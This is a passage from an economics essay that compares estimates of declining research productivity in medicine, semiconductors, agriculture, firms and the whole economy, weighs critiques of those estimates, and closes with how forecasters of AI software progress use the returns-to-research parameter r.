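Bloom and colleagues' other approach to medicine avoids the problem of drug quality by measuring how much longer people live. They looked at all cancers together, breast cancer on its own, and heart disease. For each, they estimated the years of life that people gained from a fall in the death rate, using a formula that multiplies three quantities:

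years of life saved per person = share of deaths due to the disease × remaining life expectancy × percentage fall in the disease's death rate

Suppose that cancer causes a quarter of deaths in a group of people who can expect to live another 20 years. If the death rate from cancer falls by 1%, each person gains 0.25 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.05 years on average, which is 50 years of life per 1,000 people.

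Measuring years of life saved also helps address the objection that one technology may have diminishing returns while researchers move on to a better one. The measure includes the effects of chemotherapy, gene therapy and anything else that keeps patients alive. Clancy points out that medical research could in principle stay as productive as ever by moving from mature treatments to new ones, in which case the figures would show constant research productivity.

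The economists measured research effort by counting scientific publications. Medical databases label papers by subject, so the economists could count, for example, all papers labelled as being about tumours. They also separately counted the papers that report clinical trials.

In medicine, the measured fall in research productivity varies widely with the disease and with how economists counted research. For all cancers, productivity fell 1.2-fold over about three decades when they counted all publications, but 4.8-fold when they counted clinical trials. For breast cancer, it fell 8.2-fold by publications and 22.6-fold by trials. For heart disease, over about 45 years, it fell 5.3-fold by publications and 25.3-fold by trials.

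The figures for clinical trials are worse because trials multiplied faster than other papers. Publications on cancer rose 3.5-fold while clinical trials rose 14.1-fold, so trials became about four times as common among cancer papers. The two definitions of crop research differ in much the same way. Some of the faster growth in trials may reflect a change in how doctors test treatments, with more formal trials for the same amount of underlying research. The count of all publications includes a lot of work that will never directly benefit patients, but it is less sensitive to such changes.

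Publications are a cruder measure of effort than spending. If scientists now publish more papers for the same amount of work, effort has risen less than the number of papers. But Clancy reports that the number of papers per author was stable in the twentieth century and has risen only slightly since, so the number of papers is at least a fair guide to the number of people writing them. Clinical trials may be a less consistent unit, because a trial with thousands of patients counts the same as one with thirty.

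For cancer as a whole, research productivity rose before it fell. The number of years of life saved annually through lower cancer mortality was small in the mid-1970s and had nearly tripled by the end of the period. At first it grew faster than the number of papers, so the years saved per paper appeared to rise, but later it did not keep up. Productivity fell 1.2-fold over the whole period, and the decline would be much steeper if measured from the peak.

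Timing may explain part of the early rise. Patients benefit from research years after scientists publish it, so many of the lives saved in the 1980s were the result of earlier work. Comparing papers with lives saved at around the same time makes research look unproductive while a field is building up and more productive once the treatments arrive. In the other two series, the annual gain from lower mortality was about the same at the end of the period as at the start for heart disease, and about 28% smaller for breast cancer.

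Death rates also change for reasons that have little to do with new medical research. People who stop smoking are less likely to die of cancer or heart disease, but the method attributes the years they gain to research on those diseases. Research therefore looks more productive when habits improve quickly, which could bias the trend in either direction depending on when the improvement happened.

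Guzey and colleagues object to the choice of units here too. Bloom and colleagues count years of life instead of percentage gains because, they say, life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. The critics reply that the line has a clear break. American life expectancy rose by 0.38 years per year from 1900 to 1949 but by only 0.18 from 1950 to 2010. Guzey and colleagues calculate that with percentage gains, the productivity of medical research would have fallen 1.9-fold.

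They also suggest a third option, which is to assume that life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas. The chance of dying rises steeply with age, so each additional year of life expectancy should take more ideas than the last. Under this assumption, research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

This last calculation mostly redefines the question. It assumes that each further year of life takes more ideas than the one before, and on that assumption, the ideas themselves have not become harder to produce. The research needed for another year of life rises either way, so Bloom and colleagues' version is more useful for estimating how much research it takes to keep a technology improving.

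### The annual declines side by side

The following figures come from Bloom and colleagues' 2018 slides. A minus sign means that research productivity fell.

| Measure of progress | Research counted | Total change in research productivity | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Baseline | 18-fold fall | −6.8% |
| Transistors per chip | Narrow selection | 8-fold fall | −4.8% |
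| Semiconductor TFP | Broad selection | 11-fold fall | −5.6% |
| Semiconductor TFP | Narrow selection | 5-fold fall | −3.2% |
| Corn yield | Seeds | 52.2-fold fall | −9.9% |
| Corn yield | Seeds and crop protection | 12.0-fold fall | −6.2% |
| Soybean yield | Seeds | 18.7-fold fall | −7.3% |
| Soybean yield | Seeds and crop protection | 5.8-fold fall | −4.4% |
| Cotton yield | Seeds | 3.8-fold fall | −3.4% |
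| Cotton yield | Seeds and crop protection | 1.7-fold rise | +1.3% |
| Wheat yield | Seeds | 11.7-fold fall | −6.1% |
| Wheat yield | Seeds and crop protection | 3.8-fold fall | −3.3% |
| New drugs approved | Industry research spending | 4.9-fold fall | −3.5% |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | All publications | 1.2-fold fall | −0.6% |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | Clinical trials | 4.8-fold fall | −5.1% |
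| Years of life saved, breast cancer | All publications | 8.2-fold fall | −6.8% |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | Clinical trials | 22.6-fold fall | −10.1% |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | All publications | 5.3-fold fall | −3.7% |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | Clinical trials | 25.3-fold fall | −7.2% |

The definition of research often matters as much as the choice of industry. The productivity of corn research fell by 9.9% a year if crop protection is excluded and 6.2% if it is included, a wider gap than that between the baseline figure for chips and the figure for new drugs. Several of the steepest declines come from kinds of research that were small at the start, such as seed research and clinical trials. When people move from an established kind of research into a new one, effort in the new one rises sharply even if the total hardly changes. The smaller declines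 found with wider definitions are therefore probably closer to the truth.

If λ were below 1, every decline in the table would be smaller or disappear, and the rise for cotton would be larger. With a λ of 0.75, for example, the baseline decline for chips would be 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%.

The annual decline in research productivity also depends on how quickly an industry expanded its research, so it is a poor measure of how close a technology is to running out of improvements. Research productivity fell nearly twice as fast for chips as for new drugs. Yet chip researchers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about twenty times over the period, while corn breeders doubled yields fewer than two times.

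## In which sector do returns fall off fastest?

For a given improvement in the technology, returns fall most in crop breeding and least in computer chips. Ranking the sectors by annual decline in research productivity gives nearly the opposite order, because the annual decline also depends on how quickly people have been improving the technology. A forecaster of AI software needs the decline per improvement rather than per year, since AI researchers might improve software much faster than people ever improved chips or corn.

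### Separating steepness from speed

With λ at 1, research productivity falls at β times the technology's growth rate, so dividing the annual decline by that growth rate recovers β:

β = annual decline in research productivity / annual growth rate of the technology, and r = 1/β.

Relative to the progress made, research productivity falls more slowly for chips than for the whole economy. For chips, dividing the 6.8% annual fall in research productivity by the 35% annual growth in transistors per chip gives a β of about 0.2 and an r of about 5. The same division gave a β of 3.4 and an r of about 0.3 for the whole economy. Research productivity halves in ten years for chips and in 13 for the economy, but the number of transistors on a chip doubles five times in those ten years, while TFP rises by only a little over 20% in the 13. If transistor counts and TFP had each grown by 2% a year, research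 productivity would have fallen by 0.4% a year for chips and by 6.8% for the economy.

When a technology grows at a constant rate, we can't infer β from the annual decline in research productivity alone. The 6.8% decline for chips is the rate at which companies expanded chip research, and it would still be 6.8% if the number of transistors had grown by a steady 3.5% a year instead of 35%. Bloom and colleagues make this point in their slides. Of all their cases, chips have the least diminishing returns, and research productivity fell quickly only because the industry expanded its research quickly.

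### The sectors on one scale

The table orders the sectors from the slowest fall in returns to the fastest, assuming λ = 1. The last column, 2^β, is how many times as much research each doubling of the technology takes as the doubling before it.

| Technology | Annual decline in research productivity | Annual growth of technology | β | r | Research per doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
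| Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 35% | 0.2 | 5 | 1.1 times |
| Semiconductor TFP | 5.6% | 14% | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 times |
| Sales of individual companies | 11.1% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 times |
| US agricultural TFP | 3.7% | 1.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 | 4.6 times |
| US TFP, whole economy | 5.3% | 1.6% | 3.4 | 0.3 | 11 times |
| Crop yields, seed research | 5.5% | 1.1% | 4.8 | 0.2 | 28 times |

Each doubling of chip quality takes only about 14% more research than the last, even though chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. If research effort had grown in proportion to chip quality, as it might when AI software does its own research, each doubling would have taken 57% as long as the one before. With the β for US agriculture, each doubling would have taken 2.3 times as long as the one before.

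Bloom and colleagues chose the growth rate for chips as an input. The other growth rates follow from their declines and their values of β, so they are worth checking.

The chip figure holds up well. The narrow selection of chip research raises r to 7.3, and the broad selection, adjusted for conglomerates, gives 4.6. Even Intel's research alone, which grew extremely fast, gives 2.6. Ricón's count of TSMC and the equipment makers, whose effort rose by 10.5% a year, gives 3.3. Nintil treats the continuous rate of 35% as ordinary annual growth and so gets 404 times as many transistors after twenty years, whereas doubling every two years gives 1,024 times as many. That reading of the rate would lower r to about 4.4.

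The published paper by Bloom and colleagues puts β at about 0.4 for semiconductor TFP, which implies that the industry's TFP grew by about 14% a year. Research productivity fell by 3.2% a year under the narrow selection of research, and combining that rate with 14% TFP growth would give an r of 4.4 instead of 2.5.

The same paper puts β for US agriculture at about 2.2. In a summary of the research, Wladawsky-Berger (2018) reports that agricultural research effort doubled between 1970 and 2007 while research productivity fell fourfold, or 3.7% a year. Dividing that 3.7% by TFP growth of about 1.7% a year gives the same β.

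The figures for crop yields are less consistent. Bloom and colleagues' slides give a β of 4.8 and a 5.5% annual decline in research productivity, which together imply that yields grew by about 1.1% a year. But another of the slides puts yield growth at roughly 2%, and *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives 1.5%. The 5.5% decline also differs from the simple average of the four declines for seed research, which is 6.7%. Dividing growth rates of 1.1%, 1.5% and 2% by 5.5% gives r values of 0.2, 0.27 and 0.36. These differ considerably in relative terms, but all are far below 1.

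Including crop protection research raises r for corn but doesn't change that conclusion. If corn yields grew by about 1.4% a year, as they did between 1980 and 2008, r is about 0.15 for seed research alone and 0.23 with crop protection. This method gives no usable r for cotton with crop protection, because research productivity rose, which makes β negative.

For the row on individual companies, Bloom and colleagues used Compustat accounts since 1980 to compare each company's research spending with its growth in sales, market value or employment from one decade to the next, rather than following a particular technology. In their main sample of 469 companies over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity, measured with sales, fell 9.2-fold. Only 3% of companies had roughly constant research productivity. Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that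 found the same pattern among companies in Germany and China.

Company research productivity has the steepest annual decline in the table but an r of about 0.9, close to the threshold. That number is unreliable because a company can raise its sales by taking customers from a rival, and a successful young company usually grows more slowly once it is large. When Bloom and colleagues used revenue per worker instead of sales, the annual decline shrank from 11.1% to 4.5%.

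### The unit of output

The value of r for chips depends on measuring progress by transistor density. Engineers could equally well use the width of the smallest feature they can make on a chip. Density is inversely proportional to the square of that width, so if density grows by 35% a year, the width improves by only 17.5% a year. The same research then yields half the measured growth rate, so β doubles to about 0.4 and r halves to about 2.6.

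Raising the measure of a technology to the power k multiplies r by k and divides β by k. More data can't show whether density or feature size is the right measure, because both describe the same chips equally well. An r of 1 separates speeding up from slowing down only if output is measured in a unit where a 1% gain adds 1% to research effort. For AI software, that unit would be something like the number of equally good AI researchers that a data centre can run.

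Erdil and colleagues offer a rule that narrows the choice of measure. The law of motion suits a measure that should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. If a measure grows linearly instead, its exponential may work better, and if it grows faster than exponentially, its logarithm may. The rule excludes some bad units, but transistor density and feature size both satisfy it.

Using TFP for every sector makes the comparison fairer, since TFP always measures output per unit of input. By that measure, r is 2.5 for semiconductors, 0.45 for agriculture and 0.3 for the whole economy. The order is the same as before, but r for semiconductors is now about eight times r for the whole economy, down from about 17 times. The TFP figures still aren't perfectly comparable, because statisticians have to decide how much extra output a better chip represents.

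Measuring chips by single-core speed would lower r further. Ricón found that Intel's single-core speed rose 1.5-fold between 2016 and 2020, or about 10% a year. If that pace were typical and effort grew by 6.8% a year, r would be 1.5. Four years at one struggling company are poor evidence of a long-run trend, but they show how much the estimate of 5 depends on choosing the measure whose growth has held up best.

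The dispute over whether to measure percentage or absolute gains matters most for chips because their β is between 0 and 1, where the two definitions give different results. β is above 1 for crops, agriculture and the whole economy, so their research productivity falls by either definition.

### Why medicine has no comparable r

A count of drug approvals yields a β only if we treat the number of existing medicines as the technology. Annual approvals grew about 2.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, while research effort grew 6% a year. If the stock of medicines grew at the same rate as approvals, r would be about 0.4.

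This figure isn't directly comparable to the others, because new drugs differ so much in value that doubling the number of medicines isn't the same kind of improvement as doubling crop yields. r would be 0.2 if health improved with the square root of the number of medicines, and higher than 0.4 if new drugs had become much more effective on average. Nobody has a measure of drug quality that would settle this.

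Years of life have a different problem. Life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line, so under Erdil and colleagues' rule the measure of technology should be its exponential, but the base of that exponential is arbitrary. We could say that medical technology doubles whenever life expectancy rises by five years, or by ten. Both choices produce exponential growth, but the first gives an r twice as large. Transistors and bushels at least have a natural zero, so it is meaningful to say that one chip has twice as many transistors as another.

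### When growth is speeding up or slowing down

Dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort gives the same r as 1/β only when the technology grows steadily. Chip technology is assumed to grow steadily, so the two methods agree. In US agriculture, research effort doubled while research productivity fell fourfold, so TFP growth halved. As a result, the methods disagree: the ratio of growth rates is 1.7 / 1.9, or 0.9, twice the 0.45 from 1/β.

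Write s for the annual rate at which a technology's own growth rate shrinks. It is 0 for steady growth and negative if growth is speeding up. The law of motion then gives

β · g_A = λ · g_E + s, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / (g_E + s/λ).

If s is 0, r does not depend on λ. For chips, a λ of 1 goes with a β of 0.19, and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1, but r is about 5 either way. Steady growth therefore determines the ratio of λ to β but not the value of either. Bloom and colleagues rely on this when they say that chip companies must double their research every decade to maintain Moore's law. That statement holds for any λ, because more crowding would mean that less of the decline in research productivity came from fishing out.

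A smaller λ lowers r if growth is slowing and raises it if growth is speeding up. The next table shows the size of this effect.

| Technology | Ratio of growth rates | r with λ = 1 | r with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Semiconductor TFP | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Sales of individual companies | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| US agricultural TFP | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| US TFP, whole economy | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.26 |

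Erdil and colleagues prove a more general version of the pattern in the first column. As long as effort keeps rising, r approaches the ratio of average growth rates as λ becomes very large. But a λ above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, and λ is usually thought to be at most 1. The ratio is therefore too high an estimate of r for a technology whose growth is slowing, provided that fishing out caused the slowdown.

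That proviso is the main difficulty, because growth can slow for other reasons. In agriculture, studies have found that climate change and pests can't easily explain the slowdown, so 0.45 is the better estimate and 0.9 is closer to an upper bound. For individual companies the ratio may be more accurate, since their sales growth would slow with age even if research stayed as productive. Erdil and colleagues don't recommend Bloom and colleagues' variant of the ratio either. They prefer to fit the law of motion statistically, but most of these sectors have too little data for that.

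The values for chips and semiconductors are above 1 by every method in the table, while those for agriculture and the whole economy are always below 1. Only the values for companies are above 1 by some methods and below 1 by others.

### Cost curves for 62 technologies

Six sectors make a small reference class, and there is a much larger body of data on how technologies get cheaper. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

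cost = constant · (cumulative production)^(−w)

The exponent w is the number of times the cost halves when cumulative production doubles. With a w of 0.4, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 24%. The exponent is much like r, the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used cost and production data for 62 technologies to test Wright's law against several rivals, including a generalised Moore's law in which cost falls exponentially with time. The two laws performed almost equally well, because production tends to grow exponentially while cost falls exponentially. If cumulative production grows by 20% a year and cost falls by 8% a year, Wright's law with a w of 0.4 fits the data perfectly, but so does a steady fall of 8% a year regardless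 of production.

Economists have the same problem showing that research effort raises TFP. For costs, causation probably runs both ways, because a cheaper product sells more.

A forecaster can't substitute w for r, because making more of something is different from doing more research on it. A company that opens a second identical factory adds to cumulative production without hiring any researchers. In the example above, if cost fell by 8% a year, r would be 2 if research effort grew by 4% a year and 0.5 if it grew by 16%. The cost curve and its w of 0.4 would be the same in both cases.

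The data suggest that steady exponential improvement is common, and that chips are unusual mainly in how fast they improve. Turning the cost curves into values of r would require adding up the research behind each of the 62 technologies, which Bloom and colleagues could not do for lighting and solar panels.

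## Are ideas really getting harder to find, or is something else going on?

The values of r in the last section assume that fishing out caused the whole fall in research productivity. In the US economy, research productivity fell 41-fold while TFP roughly tripled. If r and λ were both 1, research productivity would have fallen only about threefold, matching the rise in TFP. Something else would then have to explain the remaining 13-fold fall.

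The data alone can't identify the cause. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* points out that flat growth and rising research fit countless combinations of λ, β and a third exponent, which sets how much output rises when the stock of ideas grows. Bloom and colleagues hold λ and the third exponent at 1, so β alone has to explain why growth stayed flat while research rose. The essay compares this to a car that burns more fuel without accelerating any faster, which could mean that the engine is at fault or that the car is going uphill.

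Economists mostly agree about the facts. Clancy found that by nearly every measure, steady percentage progress has taken more and more research effort, and that several of the few exceptions ended at least a decade ago. He adds that all the studies he reviewed measured things that ideas are supposed to improve, rather than ideas themselves.

### Ideas might produce less growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in April 2025, counts patents to try to measure ideas more directly. It matches US patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021 to test separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

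Research seems to produce patents at least as well as before. Between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose about 1.5-fold. Citations from other firms' patents also rose per dollar. So did the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, although it peaked midway through the period. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% typically got 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more by the 2010s.

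Fort and colleagues also estimated how many patents an average firm obtained in each five-year period, adjusting for how much research it did. They ran 18 versions of this test and found a statistically significant long-run decline in only two. One of these was the most direct version, comparing patent grants with research spending. That decline is hard to interpret because the estimated effect of spending changed over the same period, and the result applies to a firm at one arbitrary level of spending.

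These findings differ greatly from the company results of Bloom and colleagues, in which research productivity measured with sales fell by 11.1% a year. The choice of companies explains some of the difference. Bloom and colleagues used publicly traded companies. When Fort and colleagues looked only at such companies, patents per research dollar ended the period slightly below where they began. Public companies' share of US patents also fell, from 63% to 55%.

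Most of the difference comes from what each team counts as output. In the Census data, growth in sales per worker stayed roughly constant while research spending rose 2.9-fold. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity therefore fell by about 3% a year in these data, compared with 4.5% a year for the companies in their own sample when they used revenue per worker.

A patent count is also an absolute amount, whereas r depends on percentage gains. Spending rose 2.9-fold, or 3% a year. Patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold, so the annual number of patents rose about 4.4-fold, or 4.2% a year. If the total stock of patents also grew 4.2% a year, measuring technology by patents would give an r of about 1.4.

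However, patents matter only to the extent that they raise output. Fort and colleagues found that when a firm's patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. Multiplying the r of 1.4 by these ratios, 0.12 and 0.37, gives an r of roughly 0.2 for the earlier period and 0.5 for the later one. This crude calculation leaves out whatever firms gain from each other's patents, which would raise r. The results are still close to the 0.3 that Bloom and colleagues obtained from TFP, even though they come from data that seem to contradict that work.

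The paper's own breakdown of growth supports the same conclusion. Patents predict 8 percentage points of sales growth at patenting firms in the first twenty years and 11 points in the next twenty. Research spending grew faster, by more than 80% between the midpoints of the two periods if it rose at a steady pace. So even the growth associated with patents took more research per percentage point in the second period.

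Fort and colleagues discuss why more research didn't lead to steadily faster growth from patents. Luck matters over short periods, and their data leave out sales from factories that American firms have moved abroad. Their measure of patent growth is also highest when a firm gets its first patent, so it has to fall afterwards.

They add evidence that something besides research has been holding growth back. After they allowed for patents, firm size and age, average growth in sales per worker declined from the early 1990s. They suspect that firms benefit less from other firms' ideas than they used to, perhaps because the largest companies have become better at shutting out rivals. A writer in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas might just be harder to sell. Clancy cites work by Dietrich Vollrath that links slower TFP growth since 2000 to causes that have little to do with technology,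 such as consumers spending more on services and workers moving around the country less.

A drag of this kind makes measured technology grow more slowly than actual technology, so the estimate of r is too low. But explaining the recent slowdown solves only a small part of the puzzle, because research effort rose 23-fold and in Romer's model growth would have risen with it. If we ignore the slowdown in TFP growth, r rises only from 0.3 to 0.36. If other forces had also taken half a percentage point a year off TFP growth since the 1930s, r would be 0.48.

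### Companies earn more from research than they used to

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) argue in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that if research productivity had really fallen by 8% to 10% a year at private companies, managers should have noticed and cut their research. They observe that companies increased it instead.

The argument is weaker than it sounds. A company with twice the sales gains twice as much from making its products 1% better, so it may be willing to pay for twice as much research to get the same improvement. Companies can therefore keep expanding their research as long as their markets grow, even if each researcher contributes a smaller percentage improvement.

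Their measurements are more informative. They used Census data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, with over 670,000 annual observations of individual plants, and compared each plant's TFP with its parent company's research spending the year before. Plants whose companies spent more on research were more productive, and the relationship became stronger over time:

| Period | Rise in TFP when a company's research doubles | Annual return on research | Estimated obsolescence per year |
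|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1991 | 0.7% | 8.8% | 12% |
| 1992–1999 | 0.7% | 5.8% | 8% |
| 2000–2007 | 0.9% | 21.6% | 24% |
| 2008–2018 | 1.3% | 23.5% | 32% |

The return is the extra annual revenue from another dollar of accumulated research, assuming past research loses 15% of its value each year. Productive companies might spend more on research because they have more money, so the economists repeated the test using only the differences in spending that they could predict from tax credits. The results were almost the same.

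Ando and colleagues then asked why returns had risen so much. Companies should keep adding research until the last dollar just pays for itself, so a high return suggests a high cost. But interest rates had fallen and tax treatment had become more generous, which should have lowered the cost. By elimination, they concluded that research loses its value faster than it used to because rivals replace products sooner. Nokia, for example, dropped its cheaper smartphones once Apple and Google had better ones. They estimated the rate of obsolescence from how much companies cut their own research when rivals do more. At a rate of 12% a year, an innovation lasts about eight years on average, and at 32% it lasts about three.

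The estimates of obsolescence are imprecise, with standard errors of 6 percentage points for the first period and 7.5 for the last. Rising obsolescence also doesn't fully explain the rise in returns. Using each period's estimated obsolescence rate instead of a constant 15%, the return still rises from about 7% to about 50%, an increase more than twice as large as the increase in obsolescence.

The rise in the effect of research on TFP is better established, because it also appears when Ando and colleagues compare each plant only with itself over time. But this comparison can't rule out that ideas are getting harder to find, because it removes anything that affects all plants in a given year. If ideas became harder to find for every company at once, the effect of doubling one company's research could stay the same or even grow. Ando and colleagues accept that narrow fields can be fished out,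 and give the number of transistors on a chip as an example.

The first column of figures in the table covers only what a company gains from its own research compared with other companies in its industry. The r for the economy also includes what companies learn from each other, from universities and from government laboratories. So although both describe how far technology improves when research doubles, it would be a mistake to read the column as an r of 0.01 to 0.02.

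Even so, the figures, taken at face value, mean that a company in the first period needed 2.7 times as much research to become 1% more productive, and a company in the last period needed 1.7 times as much. If national statistics also miss some progress because of rising obsolescence, r for the economy is higher than it looks. Ando and colleagues argue for this using a separate growth model, in which faster replacement of products can temporarily lower overall growth, but they don't give a corrected value of β.

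### The newer researchers might be less able

The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most talented people were already researchers then, the people who joined later were probably less talented on average, and the average researcher would have become less productive even if ideas had not become harder to find.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. They inferred ability from earnings, using a national survey that asks college graduates whether they do research. People who left research earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the least able researchers are the most likely to leave. People who moved into research earned more than graduates who didn't.

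By this reasoning, research still attracts able graduates. Most of the estimated decline in researchers' average ability comes from the expansion of college education, which brought many more people into the pool of potential researchers. The share of graduates who do research fell, which slightly raised researchers' average ability. As supporting evidence, Ekerdt and Wu cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially after the government expanded PhD programmes.

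The size of the decline depends heavily on their model, which assumes that the spread of natural ability in the population never changed. The model also infers ability from pay, even though pay depends on luck and bargaining too. Survey data on people who changed jobs start only in 1992, so estimates for earlier decades rely more on the assumed shape of the distribution. If schools or early childhood health improved after 1960, ability fell by less than 49%.

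Dividing research spending by graduates' wages doesn't correct for a decline in the average graduate's ability. If ability declined, the average wage would be lower than it would otherwise have been, and dividing by that lower wage would overstate the growth in effective researchers.

A 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. If ability had fallen at that rate since the 1930s, effective research effort would have grown by 3.1% a year instead of 4.3%, and r for the economy would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. Ekerdt and Wu get a larger correction from their own data, in which long-run growth is 1.85 times what economists would otherwise predict. In their formula, long-run growth is proportional to 1/β, which equals r when λ is 1, so the same factor would raise an r of 0.3 to about 0.55.

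The decline in the average ability of researchers is temporary, because the share of people who do research can't rise forever. It also wouldn't carry over to AI, because a company that wants more AI researchers can run more copies of its best one, all equally able. A forecaster who estimates r for AI from human research should therefore use the value corrected for ability, which is higher.

Copying would not remove crowding, though, and might make it worse, because a thousand copies of the same system may mostly try the same approaches to a problem, while a thousand people with different educations will try different ones. The correction for ability raises r by lowering β, but λ could be lower for identical copies than for people.

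### Institutions might waste more of the effort

Research productivity could also have fallen because of changes in how societies organise research. Clancy lists several possible causes from other studies. Companies have withdrawn from basic science, the average scientist is older, and universities increasingly judge scientists by how often others cite them, which may discourage unusual work.

Some evidence suggests that science itself has slowed. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine went to discoveries published in the previous twenty years, and the share is now closer to 50%. Scientists also cite recent papers less than they did in the 1960s. Bad institutions or the fishing out of easy ideas could explain both trends equally well. A study by Johan Chu and James Evans points more towards crowding. It found that as a field grows, the list of its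 most-cited papers changes less from year to year, possibly because scientists have too many new papers to read and fall back on the famous ones.

Specifically American problems can't be the whole explanation, because company research productivity has also fallen in Germany and China. Clancy also cites a study of TFP across more countries and industries between 1996 and 2015, which found a general decline with some exceptions.

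The differences between sectors also limit how much a shared cause can explain. Suppose worsening institutions reduced research productivity by the same percentage each year in every field. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the semiconductor industry, measured with TFP and a narrow selection of research, fell by only 3.2% a year. If institutions reduced it by more than that, ideas for better chips must have become easier to find. Institutions would have had to reduce research productivity by about 3.5% a year for seventy years to bring r for the whole economy up to 1.

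When some firms do too much research and others too little, money can be wasted even if the total amount of research stays the same. Suppose two equally good firms share 100 researchers and each firm's output rises with the square root of its research staff, which is close to what Fort and colleagues found for patents in recent years. An even split produces 14.1 units of output, and a 90–10 split produces 12.6, or about 11% less. The loss can be larger when there are many firms or when the best ones have too few researchers. But this waste looks like fishing out only if it keeps growing, because a constant amount of waste has no effect on r.

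If institutions got worse or misallocation grew, r is higher than estimated. Better research tools imply a lower r. Scientists now have computers, databases and instruments that their predecessors in the 1930s lacked, and dividing research spending by wages doesn't fully account for how much more a dollar of equipment can do. If tools made each researcher more productive while measured productivity fell, fishing out must have been stronger than it appears. Nobody has reliably measured either effect.

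### Is constant percentage growth the right yardstick?

In *Should-Read*, a short note on Bloom and colleagues' working paper, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) accepted that ideas were getting harder to find by their definition, then asked, "But why should that be the benchmark?" He also thought it unsurprising that new inventions would add less to people's well-being now that people are so much richer.

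The benchmark of constant percentage growth comes from growth theory. Clancy explains that in standard models, income per person grows by a constant percentage each year if technology does. Bloom and colleagues gave much the same reason for using this benchmark in their reply to Guzey and his co-authors, who preferred to count absolute gains.

Clancy points out that the benchmark is less demanding than it first appears, because it holds fixed spending divided by wages rather than the number of scientists. If wages quadruple, spending must also quadruple to keep that input fixed, so the same number of scientists can have four times as much money for equipment and materials.

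The critics' definition raises the value of β above which ideas count as getting harder to find from 0 to 1, but it doesn't change r. When λ is 1, a field where β is exactly 1 is therefore on the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

The value of r depends heavily on which research counts as effort, but not on the choice of yardstick. American corn is a rough example. In Clancy's simplified figures, constant agricultural research adds a constant number of bushels a year, which implies a β of 1 and makes r equal to λ. So r would be 1 without crowding, or 0.5 if λ is 0.5, compared with about 0.2 when Bloom and colleagues count only seed research. Clancy's figures are a poor basis for estimating r for corn, because they include research on cattle and farm machinery, which does little for corn yields.

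Percentages are the natural way to measure improvements in AI software that does its own research, because each improvement of a fixed absolute size would add a smaller percentage to the research workforce than the one before.

### What is left of the values of r

Falling ability is the only one of these explanations with an estimate that we can apply to each sector. The following table assumes that researchers' ability fell by 1.2% a year in every sector and that λ is 1. The last column gives the annual fall in research productivity that causes other than fishing out would have to explain for r to reach 1.

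| Technology | r as estimated | r corrected for ability | Fall to explain for r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5 | 6 | already above 1 |
| Semiconductor TFP | 2.5 | 3.2 | already above 1 |
| Sales of individual companies | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1% a year |
| US agricultural TFP | 0.45 | 0.7 | 2.0% a year |
| US TFP, whole economy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.5% a year |
| Crop yields, seed research | 0.2 | 0.26 | 4.4% a year |

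The values for chips are the least vulnerable to these explanations, because most of the explanations would push r further above 1. The values still depend on how much research tools have improved and on whether chips are measured by transistors or by something else.

The estimate for agriculture is less certain than it looked. Correcting for ability brings r to 0.7, but this is still based on fishing out being the cause of the slowdown in agricultural TFP growth. If something else caused the slowdown, r would be about 2.4, because effective research effort would have grown by only 0.7% a year while TFP grew by 1.7%. Climate and pests don't seem to have caused it, but weaker institutions might have. For individual companies, r could easily be above or below 1.

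r probably stays below 1 for crop seeds and the whole economy. Correcting for ability and for a drag of half a percentage point a year on TFP growth would bring r for the economy to about 0.7, even if fishing out had caused none of the slowdown.

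## How have forecasters of AI progress used these estimates?

Forecasters have used the economists' law of motion much more often than the economists' values of r. They usually fill it in with data on AI, and when a forecast includes an estimate for chips, it mostly uses that estimate to model chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, however, Davidson and Houlden (2025) lower their estimate of r for AI software from 1.7 to 1.2 on the grounds that returns fall off faster in most other fields.

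### The equation

In a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson assume that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles AI software a constant number of times, r. They defend this assumption in an appendix, partly on theoretical grounds. Suppose that ten problems in a field take between one and two years of work each, ten take between two and four years, and so on. Researchers who start with the easiest problems solve about ten more each time they double their total effort. If each solution improves the software by a similar percentage, each doubling of effort doubles the software the same number of times.

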